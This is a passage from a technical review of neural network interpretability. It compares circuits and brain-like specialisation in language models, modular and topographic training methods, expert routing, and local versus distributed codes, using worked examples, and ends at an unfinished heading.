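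The most demanding comparison involved two parsing tasks. The models had to identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a short sentence such as "many students study". Both tasks require grouping the parts of a sequence, and some experiments on people suggest that language and arithmetic interact in this grouping. In the models, neither task's circuit could do the other task.

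### What overlap can show about mechanisms

Low overlap between circuits does not prove that two tasks use different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five small models the same copying task with rarer or more common words and searched for a circuit each time. The 75 circuits looked specialised for word frequency, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words produced different circuits. A network with redundant paths contains many adequate circuits, and the search algorithm returns one of them.

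Hanna's and Kisako's groups used a different algorithm, so the instability may be smaller in their results. Still, the instability is a good reason to trust their faithfulness scores more than their overlaps. Kisako and colleagues make a similar point, that counting all connections equally understates how much two tasks have in common if a few shared connections have most of the effect.

High overlap between the components used in two tasks can also mislead, because the same component may do different things in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a shared attention head can respond to different facts in each task and affect later components differently. Brain regions also take part in many tasks, and the relations between their activity change from task to task.

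Han's lesions are the best evidence for specialisation because they show effects on behaviour, not just membership of a set. Together, the studies support a division between language and formal reasoning. The evidence for divisions between kinds of reasoning is weaker. It comes mainly from one study, whose result for the social domain was uncertain.

### Similar organisation and similar computation

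Nobody trained these models to keep their functions separate. Han and colleagues suggest that separate units protect different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model works and while it learns. Another explanation for specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, because only some cells need to be active for any one task. Han and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole reason, because language models have no such energy constraint. They compare specialisation in brains and models to wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats because both had to solve the problem of flight.

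The comparison also shows the limits of the argument, because wings built differently can serve the same purpose. The models are also not a fully independent case, because they learned from text that people wrote, which may already keep sums, feelings and falling objects largely apart. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner. They assigned each task to a brain network based on what is generally known about that network.

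Models may also divide up their work like the brain but do the work itself differently. In Kisako's study, the circuits for calculating could not fully work out which part of an expression to calculate first, which a person would need to do before solving "6 + 2 * 5". Kisako and colleagues speculate that the models use a collection of shortcuts instead of going step by step. Lesioned models rarely show the combinations of symptoms seen in people with aphasia, which is another reason to doubt that they work as the brain does.

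*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that most resemble brain activity are also the parts that most affect its answers. People and models completed sequences such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. Electrodes at the front of each person's head recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. For each of eight types of sequence, the researchers averaged the EEG signals that followed each glance at a symbol, then used representational similarity analysis to compare them with the output of every attention head. They also used patching to estimate each head's effect on the answer.

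Across 17 models, the two scores were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. The researchers then removed heads in order of each score and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of heads at random.

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy, in points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the answer | 42.6 | 12.5% |
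| Most similar to the EEG signal | 12.8 | 24.5% |

The researchers chose the heads in the first row for their effect on this task, so random heads are a fairer comparison for the brain-like ones. The brain-like heads matter somewhat, because removing them did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

The test also used a narrow measure of brain activity. Eight types of sequence give only 28 pairs to compare, and the signal may reflect how people looked at the symbols as much as how they reasoned about them. Other recordings might therefore pick out more important heads. The language units found with AlKhamissi's localiser, for example, predicted brain recordings and also mattered for the model's performance.

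One group of heads attended mostly to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA, which is also where people tended to look. But these heads mattered less for the model's reasoning than heads chosen at random. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best fitted this description, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50%. It also isn't clear why people look at that symbol, since in five of the eight types of sequence it is the right answer.

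## Can a network be trained to keep its functions in separate places?

Han and colleagues found partly separate units for language and reasoning in models not trained to separate them, but they had to search for those units task by task. Other researchers have changed the training so that units with related functions end up together and are easy to find. Most borrow an explanation from neuroscience for why cells with related functions lie near each other in the brain.

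Long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so a brain benefits when cells that exchange many signals are close together. An artificial network has no such pressure. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their weights, changes neither the function the network computes nor the usual training losses, so a unit's position in its layer is arbitrary.

### Charging for long connections

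Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, made the place matter. Their method, *brain-inspired modular training*, arranges each layer as a row of units with positions $x$ from 0 to 1, and puts the rows a distance $y_*$ apart. A connection between unit $j$ in one row and unit $k$ in the next has the length

$$d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

The number $A$ sets how much sideways distance counts. Training then minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus a charge for every connection, equal to its length times the size of its weight:

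$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|$$

A similar but smaller penalty applies to each unit's constant term. If $A$ is zero, all connections are equally long, and the penalty becomes a standard one that only favours small weights.

Consider a network with two inputs, P and Q, and two outputs, R and S. P and R are at position 0, and Q and S are at position 1. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.5$, which Liu and colleagues used for several tasks, a straight connection has length 0.5 and a diagonal one has length 2.5. Suppose the useful weights happen to be on the diagonals.

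| Connection | Size of weight | Cost at first | Cost after R and S swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to R | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| P to S | 3 | 7.50 | 1.50 |
| Q to R | 2 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Q to S | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 12.60 | 3.00 |

The swap cuts the penalty by three-quarters without changing any output. Gradual training would have trouble finding this arrangement, because it would have to weaken the useful diagonal weights before the straight ones could replace them, making predictions worse in the meantime. The method therefore pauses training every 200 steps, picks the units in each layer with the largest total weights, and makes whichever swap shortens their connections most. After the swap in the example, the two small weights are on the diagonals, where the penalty pushes them towards zero five times as hard as on a straight connection. If they reach zero, two separate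 modules remain, P to S and Q to R.

The trained networks developed structures like this. One network, trained to compute both $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which share no inputs, split into two parallel parts with no visible connections between them. Another, trained to compute $\sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2}$, developed a layer with a single active unit, whose activation closely followed the quantity under the square root.

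The clearest explanation came from a network that sorted points into two interlocking crescents. Training left it with six useful hidden units, few enough for Liu and colleagues to write the whole classifier as a formula with 13 constants. The formula is a global explanation, since anyone can use it to work out the network's decision for any point by hand. The researchers also deleted the remaining weights one at a time and plotted how the boundary between the classes moved.

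Their account of a network for modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59) is less convincing. The diagram showed three modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if each module could usually find the answer alone, the other two should have outvoted the missing one. The large losses suggest instead that each module supplies a necessary part of the answer. The diagram showed where the modules were, but lesions were needed to test how they depended on each other, and the lesion results can still be interpreted in more than one way.

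A tidy layout also doesn't guarantee that individual units represent individual quantities. In a small transformer that had to infer the slope of a line from one example, no single unit determined the slope, and pairs of units encoded it non-linearly. The same task can also produce different layouts. Adding random noise of about a millionth to a network's initial weights considerably changed the later part of its diagram, although the diagram kept its general tree shape.

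The penalty on connections made most of these networks somewhat less accurate. On three sets of formulas, the error grew by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though it remained small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which means a third more mistakes. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the crescents, modular addition and a task about permutations. All of these were toy problems, and a laptop processor could train a network for any of them in two hours or less. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, with 400 hidden units on a square grid. Liu and colleagues asked whether the method would still work for large language models. Even if it did, the results might be less readable, because a diagram that a person can take in at a glance has room for perhaps a few dozen active connections.

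### Rewarding neighbours for responding alike

*Topographic* models also give units positions, but instead of charging for connections they reward units that lie near each other for having similar activations. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a language model this way, combining the usual prediction of the next token with a loss for spatial smoothness. A later model from some of the same researchers uses a loss of this type with the following definition. For each pair of units in a small neighbourhood, $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between their activations over many inputs, and the proximity $p_{ij}$ is 1 divided by 1 plus the distance between them. The loss is

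$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spatial}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \text{corr}(r_{ij},\, p_{ij})\big)$$

It is 0 if the correlations between units fall off exactly in line with their proximity, and 1 if the pattern is perfectly reversed.

Imagine three places on a line, at 0, 1 and 3, and units whose activations correlate as follows.

| Pair of places | Proximity | Correlation, poor layout | Correlation, good layout |
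|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The loss is about 0.91 in the poor layout, where the two units that respond alike are at opposite ends, and about 0.01 in the good one, where they are neighbours. Training only pushes each unit to respond more like the units around it, and the formula has no term for faces, verbs or any other category.

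In TopoLM, units formed clusters that responded to recognisable groups of texts. Rathi and colleagues report that these clusters closely match those in the brain's language system, and suggest that a single spatial objective drives the organisation of the human system too. Some clusters were to be expected, since the loss rewards them. Their match with the brain's clusters is better evidence, because the loss doesn't specify what any cluster should respond to. *Topoformer* (2025) instead obtained maps by restricting which units can interact, and reports no significant loss of performance in a BERT-type model, an older design that fills in missing words.

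The largest test, from June 2026, is AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues' *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started from an existing model of three billion weights that accepts text, images and sound. After each layer they inserted a matrix that converts the activations into positions on a sheet, followed by its inverse, which converts them back. They joined the sheets of all 100 layers into one, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them. Then they trained this model, Topo-Omni, on 4,364 videos to reproduce the original model's captions and to make the sheet smooth.

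This design probably explains why the layout had so little effect on performance. Topo-Omni's matrices can gather related activity onto neighbouring coordinates without changing what the next layer receives, much as a rotation could scatter AlexNet's readable units without changing any decision. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sounds and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.4% for the original model and 43.7% for a copy trained on the same videos without the spatial loss. None of these differences is significant.

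AlKhamissi and colleagues then used localisers from brain imaging to look for clusters. They found clusters for faces, scenes, objects and written words in the part of the sheet that handles vision, and clusters for the language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks in the part that handles language. The language cluster's preference for sentences over non-words was strong, at 1.39 standard deviations, but the theory of mind cluster's preference for false beliefs over outdated photographs was only 0.15. The face cluster's responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the brain's face area.

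The copy trained without the spatial loss reproduced the human response profiles about as well, so the loss added location to a selectivity that the model already had. The separation was also less complete than the maps suggest. The researchers restricted their search for visual clusters to the vision part of the sheet, and without this restriction, selective units turned up in the language part too. (They found something similar in people, whose visual categories also engage areas outside the visual system.)

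The model relied on its face cluster to recognise faces. When the researchers suppressed the top 10% of the cluster's units, the model almost never identified a face, but it still recognised bodies, scenes and objects about as well as before. Suppressing the clusters for other categories barely affected face recognition. When the researchers instead drove 15% of the face units, the model reported a face in nearly every video. Driving the body, scene and object clusters had much weaker effects. Suppression steered units away from their average activations for faces, while driving steered them towards those averages. The suppressed units therefore signalled that no face was present, which may have reduced face recognition more than a neutral lesion would have.

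The sheet is less useful for explaining a decision than the pictures suggest. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that localisers allow similar lesions in models without a layout, since a program can switch off scattered units as easily as adjacent ones. Surgery and magnetic stimulation can't target scattered neurons so easily, so the compact clusters are more useful for planning experiments on brains. The researchers also used the model to look for brain areas that nobody had described. They grouped video clips by meaning using another model, kept the groupings that produced distinct activity on Topo-Omni's sheet, and checked them against brain scans of 83 people watching the clips. Clips of animals and of natural landscapes each produced a cluster of responses in the right prefrontal cortex. This is an interesting lead for neuroscience, but it rests on one set of scans, and the researchers say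 a version of the model without the spatial loss could also have supplied the groupings.

### Assigning functions to experts

A smoothness loss does not specify where in the network each function will develop. A researcher can instead build separate parts and decide in advance what each will do. Many large language models already have a suitable design, the *mixture of experts*. Each layer contains several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small *router* selects which experts process each token.

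Ordinary training doesn't reliably make the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialize by subject, despite their name. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) examined Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights and 128 experts. Most of its apparent modularity disappeared in a causal test that the researchers had registered in advance.

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, assigned the functions themselves. They took existing language models and copied every transformer block four times, so that each layer had a language expert, a logic expert, a social expert and a world expert. The first three correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. The world expert corresponds to the *default mode network*, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine, and which helps them connect events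 over a long story. Training had three stages:

1. **Experts.** The researchers collected 3,055 questions with step-by-step answers, many of them written by OpenAI's model o1. GPT-4o labelled each phrase of an answer with one of the four experts. During training, each token went to the expert on its label, and only the experts' weights changed.
2. **Router.** They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
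3. **Everything.** They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels, leaving the router to choose one expert per token in every layer.

The small first stage had a lasting effect. At the end of the third stage, the router still sent sums mostly to the logic expert and emotional situations mostly to the social expert, although nothing in that stage required it. Early layers mainly used the language expert and later layers sent tokens to the others, an order the researchers had not imposed. Across 1,000 six-word sentences, the router's preference for the social expert correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence concerned mental states.

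The routing could still just sort text by topic, so the researchers removed experts to find out whether they differed in ability. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered accuracy on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert raised it slightly. Removing the language expert harmed performance on nearly everything. This is good evidence that the logic expert does something for mathematics that the social expert doesn't. It isn't a double dissociation, because none of the tests in this experiment was mainly about social reasoning, where removing the social expert should lower accuracy. On the broader tests MMLU and BBH, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

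The localisers gave a partly independent check. The contrast between hard and easy sums picked out units mostly in the logic expert. The language contrast selected more units from the language expert in early layers but more from the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind contrast did poorly at finding the social expert, as its record in ordinary models might suggest.

To measure any loss in accuracy, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two comparison models on the same data. One was an ordinary model without experts, and the other had four experts per layer with no assigned functions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

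| Starting model and version | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 36.8 | 4.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, unassigned experts | 30.5 | 3.7 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, assigned experts | 34.7 | 4.6 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 58.0 | 14.4 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unassigned experts | 51.6 | 12.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, assigned experts | 57.2 | 13.0 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

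Assigning functions to the experts clearly improved results on GSM8K compared with leaving them unassigned. But the ordinary 3B model beat the version with assigned experts on all four tests, by 3.2 points on MMLU, so the claim that the design matches or outperforms its baselines is too generous at this size. The researchers also report higher scores after removing the least relevant expert. For MMLU and BBH, however, they picked the best result for each group of questions after seeing the scores, which would raise the average even if removing experts had only random effects. The design needs about four times as much memory for its blocks, although each token passes through only one expert per layer.

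The largest starting model tested had 3 billion weights. Copying only the feed-forward parts, as in a standard mixture of experts, produced the intended division in a model with 1 billion weights but not in those with 1.7 billion or 3 billion.

Larger sets of experts can be made separable, at least in the sense that a model can work without most of them. The Decoder describes EMO, a model with 128 experts that lost about one percentage point of performance when researchers kept only 32 of them and about three points when they kept 16. A standard mixture of experts lost 10 to 15 points. A model with fewer experts takes fewer resources to run, but removing experts doesn't by itself reveal what any of them computes.

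Unlike ordinary models, the four-expert model lets users see which expert handled each token. A public demonstration, the *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, displays this and lets them switch experts off. EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the researchers work, presents it as a way to understand how the model reaches its answers. In sample conversations, a model with only its language and logic experts gave analytical advice, and one with its language and social experts was more sympathetic. So a user could learn that a cold reply came from the logic expert. But each expert is as large as all the blocks of the original model combined, and its units are no easier to interpret. If the model gets a sum wrong, the display will probably show that the logic expert handled the numbers, and the researcher will still have to look for the cause in a full-sized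 network.

### Giving each unit a goal of its own

All of these methods organise groups of units, but *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023) starts with the single unit. In ordinary training, the whole network has one loss, and each unit takes on whatever role helps to reduce it. The framework instead gives every unit its own goal, defined in terms of the information the unit's output carries.

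Information theory measures information in bits, with one bit for the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. Suppose a unit has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and an output $Y$. *Partial information decomposition* divides what the inputs together reveal about the output into four parts:

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S$$

$U_1$ is information that only the first input provides, and $U_2$ is information that only the second provides. $R$ is redundant information, which either input provides on its own, and $S$ is synergistic information, which takes both inputs. For example, let each input be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the inputs are independent and the unit copies the first, $U_1$ is one bit and the rest are zero. If the two inputs are always equal and the unit copies them, the whole bit is redundant. If they are independent and the unit outputs 1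 only when they differ, the bit is synergistic, because neither input alone provides any information about the output.

A unit's goal is then a weighted sum of these parts:

$$G = \gamma_1 U_1 + \gamma_2 U_2 + \gamma_3 R + \gamma_4 S$$

The researcher chooses the numbers $\gamma$, and training adjusts the unit's weights to raise $G$. A large positive $\gamma_3$, for instance, makes the unit respond to what its two inputs have in common.

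*What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) argues that a unit generally needs three signals: the input, a signal about which parts of the input are relevant, and a signal that lets units divide the work among themselves. In a digit classifier, these could be the image, the correct label and the activations of the other units in the layer. A sensible goal for a unit would be to carry information about the image that is also about the label and that no other unit carries. With three signals the decomposition has 18 parts instead of four, so the researchers had a program search for the best weighting of the parts and then interpreted the result.

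They report performance comparable to that of backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight affects the whole network's loss. That is impressive for units that use only local signals, but the result is for classification tasks, and a method that must estimate 18 quantities for every unit would be hard to extend to a language model. The goals are also somewhat arbitrary, because theorists disagree about how to define redundancy and different definitions give different values.

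The goals explain why a unit learns what it does more clearly than anything in ordinary training, but they are much less help in explaining a particular decision. A researcher may know that a unit carries information about the digit that no other unit has, and still need to examine its weights, or the images that excite it, to learn that it responds to the closed loop of a 6.

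## Why are codes that generalise well hard to state as rules?

A unit that responds to only one thing is easy to describe, but what a network learns through that unit doesn't carry over to anything else. This is a serious drawback because networks are useful mainly for handling inputs outside their training data. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a set of coloured shapes simple enough to work through the conflict between ease of description and generalisation by hand. Chris Olah's note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) uses these shapes to argue that "distributed code" covers two strategies with very different effects on generalisation.

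### Sixteen coloured shapes

Suppose a network has to represent circles, squares, triangles and stars, each in red, green, black or white, using units that can only be on or off.

| Code | Units needed | Units that are on for a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One, which stands for red circles and nothing else |
| Compositional | 8 | One for red and one for circles |
| Dense | 4 | An arbitrary pattern, such as on, off, on, on |

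A later unit has to learn to detect red. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and outputs "red" if the total is above zero. It is trained on circles, squares and triangles in all four colours, then tested on stars. Ordinary training changes a weight only if its input is on for at least one training example.

With the compositional code, the detector might end up with a weight of 2 from the "red" unit, weights of 0 from the others, and $b = -1$. A red star then gets a score of $2 - 1 = 1$ and a green star gets $-1$. Both answers are right, although the detector has never received a star.

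With the local code, the four star units were off throughout training, so their weights never changed. If all the weights started at zero, every star gets the score $b$ whatever its colour. The detector can therefore classify all twelve training shapes correctly and still give red and green stars the same answer.

With the dense code, the detector may fail even on shapes it has trained on. A linear detector can separate red from the rest for only 88 of the 1,820 possible choices of the four patterns that stand for red shapes.

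The local code does better on a different kind of task. Suppose a unit should respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With the local code, it needs only a weight of 1 from each of the first two units and $b = -0.5$. With the compositional code, the weights for black, white, circle and triangle would have to satisfy four conditions:

$$w_B + w_C + b > 0, \qquad w_W + w_T + b > 0$$
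$$w_B + w_T + b \le 0, \qquad w_W + w_C + b \le 0$$

Adding the two conditions in the first line makes $w_B + w_W + w_C + w_T + 2b$ greater than zero. Adding the two in the second line makes the same sum zero or less, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions. This type of problem is known as *exclusive or* (XOR).

The compositional code succeeds at the first task and fails at the second because the detector adds one contribution for the colour and another for the shape, whatever the combination. Red therefore counts as much for a star as for a circle, but the detector can't treat a black circle as a special case. Of the $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways to sort the sixteen coloured shapes into "yes" and "no", a linear detector can produce all from the local code, 6,902 from the compositional code and 1,882 from the dense one.

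A rule such as "yes for black circles and white triangles" is a list of cases, and a local code has a unit for each case. People can read such a rule at once, but it doesn't cover black stars. A network with a compositional code can follow the rule if it has another layer, with one unit for black circles and one for white triangles. Those two units form a local code, so what the network learns through them applies only to those two cases.

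### Composition competes with superposition

Olah calls the eight-unit code's strategy *composition*, because independent features combine to represent each shape. The four-unit code instead uses *superposition*, storing more things than it has units. A pattern used for one strategy can't be used for the other. If each of $m$ units is on or off, they can form $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ different patterns, so $n$ can't be larger than $m$. If only one thing is present at a time, the same units can represent $2^m$ things. Eight units can therefore store eight features that combine freely, or 256 things that never occur together.

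Only composition helps with new combinations. The units for "red" and "star" determine the pattern for a red star even if the network has never seen one. If a network assigns dense patterns arbitrarily, the pattern for a red star has no more in common with those for other red shapes than with those for green ones, so the network learns nothing about red stars from training on other red shapes. Olah argues that generalising well and storing more features than units come from different strategies, and that a network has to give up some of one advantage to get more of the other, although writers often credit distributed codes with both.

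A network can mix the strategies if few features are present at once. If at most two of sixteen features occur together, there are $1 + 16 + 120 = 137$ possible combinations, which is fewer than the 256 patterns of eight units. Another of Thorpe's codes works this way. It uses separate units for colour and shape, but the colours share units with one another, and so do the shapes.

The extreme version has two units for colour and two for shape, which is no more than the dense code needs. If red is the only colour with both of its units on, a detector with a weight of 1 on each colour unit and $b = -1.5$ picks out red for every shape, including stars. So the number of units doesn't determine whether a code generalises. But the two colour units can't represent red and green at the same time, which a code with eight units could do.

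This also exposes a weakness of probes, which can detect a property even when the code has no feature for it. A linear probe trained on all sixteen shapes would detect red perfectly from the local code, which has only four separate units for red things. To discover this, a researcher has to train the probe on some combinations and test it on the others.

### Chimpanzees and onions

Hinton and colleagues argued in 1986 that generalisation is automatic in a distributed code. In their example, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. Suppose a network represents each kind of ape by four active units, three that all apes share and one of its own. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights from their four units to a "likes onions" output each rise from 0 to 0.25, so chimpanzees score 1. Gorillas score 0.75,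 because they share three of those units. In a local code, where each kind of ape has a single unit, the gorilla unit's weight would still be 0, and the network's designer would have to add a process that spreads activity between units for similar things.

The network then learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions. Ordinary training, continued until all three known apes have the right scores, ends with these weights:

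| Unit | Weight to "likes onions" |
|---|---|
| Each of the three shared ape units | 0.1 |
| Chimpanzee's own unit | 0.7 |
| Gibbon's own unit | −0.3 |
| Orangutan's own unit | −0.3 |
| Gorilla's own unit | 0 |

Gorillas now score 0.3, lower than before but higher than at the start. Most of the knowledge about onions has moved to the unit that distinguishes chimpanzees from other apes, without anyone having to specify that chimpanzees were an exception.

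What this network has learned is hard to state as a rule. "Apes like onions" is wrong for two of the three known apes, and "only chimpanzees like onions" leaves out the 0.3 for gorillas. Hinton and colleagues describe such a system as applying many partly fitting rules at once, each to the degree that it is relevant. They thought higher-level descriptions could only approximate such a mechanism. Codes that generalise well are probably hard to state as rules mainly because the network's answer for a new case is a sum of partial resemblances, while the condition of a readable rule is either met or not.

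Automatic generalisation is sometimes a drawback. If a network has to remember unrelated facts, the sharing of units that lets it generalise also makes each new fact disrupt the old ones, which researchers call interference.

### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

These examples are small and hand-made, but in 2018 Morcos and colleagues looked for evidence in trained image classifiers. They shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data, so that a network could learn the shuffled labels only by memorising individual images. Then they removed units in random order and measured how quickly accuracy on the training images fell. It fell sooner in networks trained on shuffled labels than in networks trained on the true ones. The same was true when they added random noise to all units, which also disturbs mixtures of units.

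The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. The researchers trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The five networks that did best on new images withstood lesions better than the five that did worst. In another set of networks, trained with 96 combinations of settings, resistance to lesions had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images.

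Morcos and colleagues reason that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random lesion is more likely to hit something the network depends on. This is plausible, but it concerns how much a network stores and reveals little about the type of code. A network could also resist lesions by keeping spare copies of local units. Morcos and colleagues raise this possibility for dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Networks trained with shuffled labels and dropout resisted lesions until the share of units lesioned exceeded about the share switched off in training, then deteriorated quickly.

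Removing units with high class selectivity did no more harm than removing others. In the CIFAR-10 networks it tended to do less, with a correlation of −0.43 between a unit's selectivity and its importance. But lesions can't show whether a network needs to *learn* selective units in the first place, so *Selectivity considered harmful* changed the training instead. Leavitt and Morcos added the average class selectivity index of the hidden units, $\overline{SI}$, to the loss:

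$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. On Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered the average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, and accuracy returned to about its original level. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy with a twentieth of its usual selectivity. Even the smallest reward tested lowered accuracy, and a large one reduced it to about 25% on Tiny ImageNet.

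The penalty might have moved selectivity into mixtures of units instead of reducing it. To check, the researchers searched each layer for the mixtures with the highest selectivity. They found that the penalty had reduced this maximum too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

These results show that image classifiers can do without hidden units devoted to single classes, but not that the codes that replaced them were hard to read. If each of the sixteen coloured shapes were a class, a unit in the local code would have a selectivity index of 1, a unit in the compositional code 0.67, and a unit in the dense code about 0.36. A penalty on selectivity could therefore push a network towards composition or superposition, and the index doesn't distinguish between them. A unit for wheels, which helps to recognise cars, buses and bicycles, would also score lower than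 a unit for buses alone, but would be at least as useful in an explanation.

### What later experiments changed

Later evidence on selective units was less negative. In a follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos found that rewarding selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake), while penalising it made them more resistant to naturally occurring distortions. So which networks generalise better depends partly on which new cases they face.

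Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn selective units if they don't need them. They trained ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet dataset for 90 epochs (passes through the training images). In the early and middle layers, class selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Removing the most selective units did more damage in those first epochs than later, but removing random units did even more damage at every stage. In the last group of layers, selective units remained important throughout training.

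The researchers then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers twenty times as strongly as had worked best on Tiny ImageNet. Networks trained with this penalty from the beginning did clearly worse than those without it. Networks penalised only from the second epoch or later did almost as well as those without it. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help either.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective units are crude shortcuts that appear while the network is still close to linear, and that those in a finished network are mostly left over from this phase. The activations of early and late layers were very similar at the start of training, which fits this explanation. But the claim that such units are *necessary* in the first epoch depends on a severe penalty on selectivity. A penalty of the strength that had helped on Tiny ImageNet made little difference, even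 when applied from the beginning. A very strong extra term in the loss may disrupt training when it is most sensitive, and the researchers say they don't know how early selectivity helps. Like the earlier studies, theirs tested only image classifiers.

### The case for local codes

Jeffrey Bowers thinks that researchers dismissed local codes too quickly. In *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, he argues that trained networks often develop these codes and that they serve a purpose (Bowers, 2017). His main argument is about representing several things at once. When a compositional code represents a red circle and a green square together, the units for red, green, circle and square are all on. A green circle and a red square would produce the same pattern. A local code avoids this problem because it has a separate unit for each coloured shape, so the two pairs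 turn on different units.

Bowers uses this ambiguity to explain the local units in small memory networks, which learned distributed codes when they had to hold only one item. Martin's experiments count against that explanation, but the ambiguity is real, and a network that has to represent several objects needs some way around it. The neuroscientist David Marr offered a second argument, proposing that highly selective cells in the hippocampus let an animal store new memories quickly without overwriting old ones. This is the reverse of the example of the apes, because a local code can record a fact about chimpanzees without affecting the network's representation of gorillas.

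Local codes may also cope well with noise. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* concludes that distributed codes need more neurons to detect a feature as efficiently in noisy data, but are more versatile. Gale and colleagues found some support for local codes' tolerance of noise in their survey of small networks, where the average number of local units rose from 18 without dropout to 74 when dropout switched off 90% of the hidden layer at each step. If 20% of units are off, a pattern spread over many units always loses about a fifth of its information, while a single local unit is intact four times out of five, and spare copies can replace it when it is off. But at the dropout rates people normally use, the number of local units barely changed.

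The survey also found more local units when there were fewer training examples per class, and very few when the network had one output unit per class. Gale and colleagues left open whether local units indicate good generalisation or overtraining. AlexNet has one output unit per class, which may help explain why the same group later found no strict local codes in it. The activation-maximisation images that Bowers partly relied on in 2017 are also weak evidence of a local code.

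Bowers concludes that to generalise, networks need symbols, meaning parts that keep their identity wherever they occur, and doesn't claim that a local code for whole objects would do better. In one example, a network recalled new sequences of six letters but failed when a sequence began with a letter that had never been first in training. As with the red star, nothing learned about the letter in other positions carried over to the first. Another network recognised the word "cow" from letters in positions one to three but couldn't find it in "browncow". These were small networks, and their failures don't show what much larger ones can do. But the proposed remedy is composition, and a unit for the letter C in any position is as easy to describe as a unit for C in first position.

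Whether a code is local or distributed also depends on what we take it to represent. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, describe a network with one unit for each letter. The code looks local when one letter activates one unit and distributed when two letters activate two, although the network is the same. Similarly, the "red" unit of the compositional code is a local code for redness and part of a distributed code for red circles, so a code can be general and still have units that people can interpret.

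### How strict is the trade-off?

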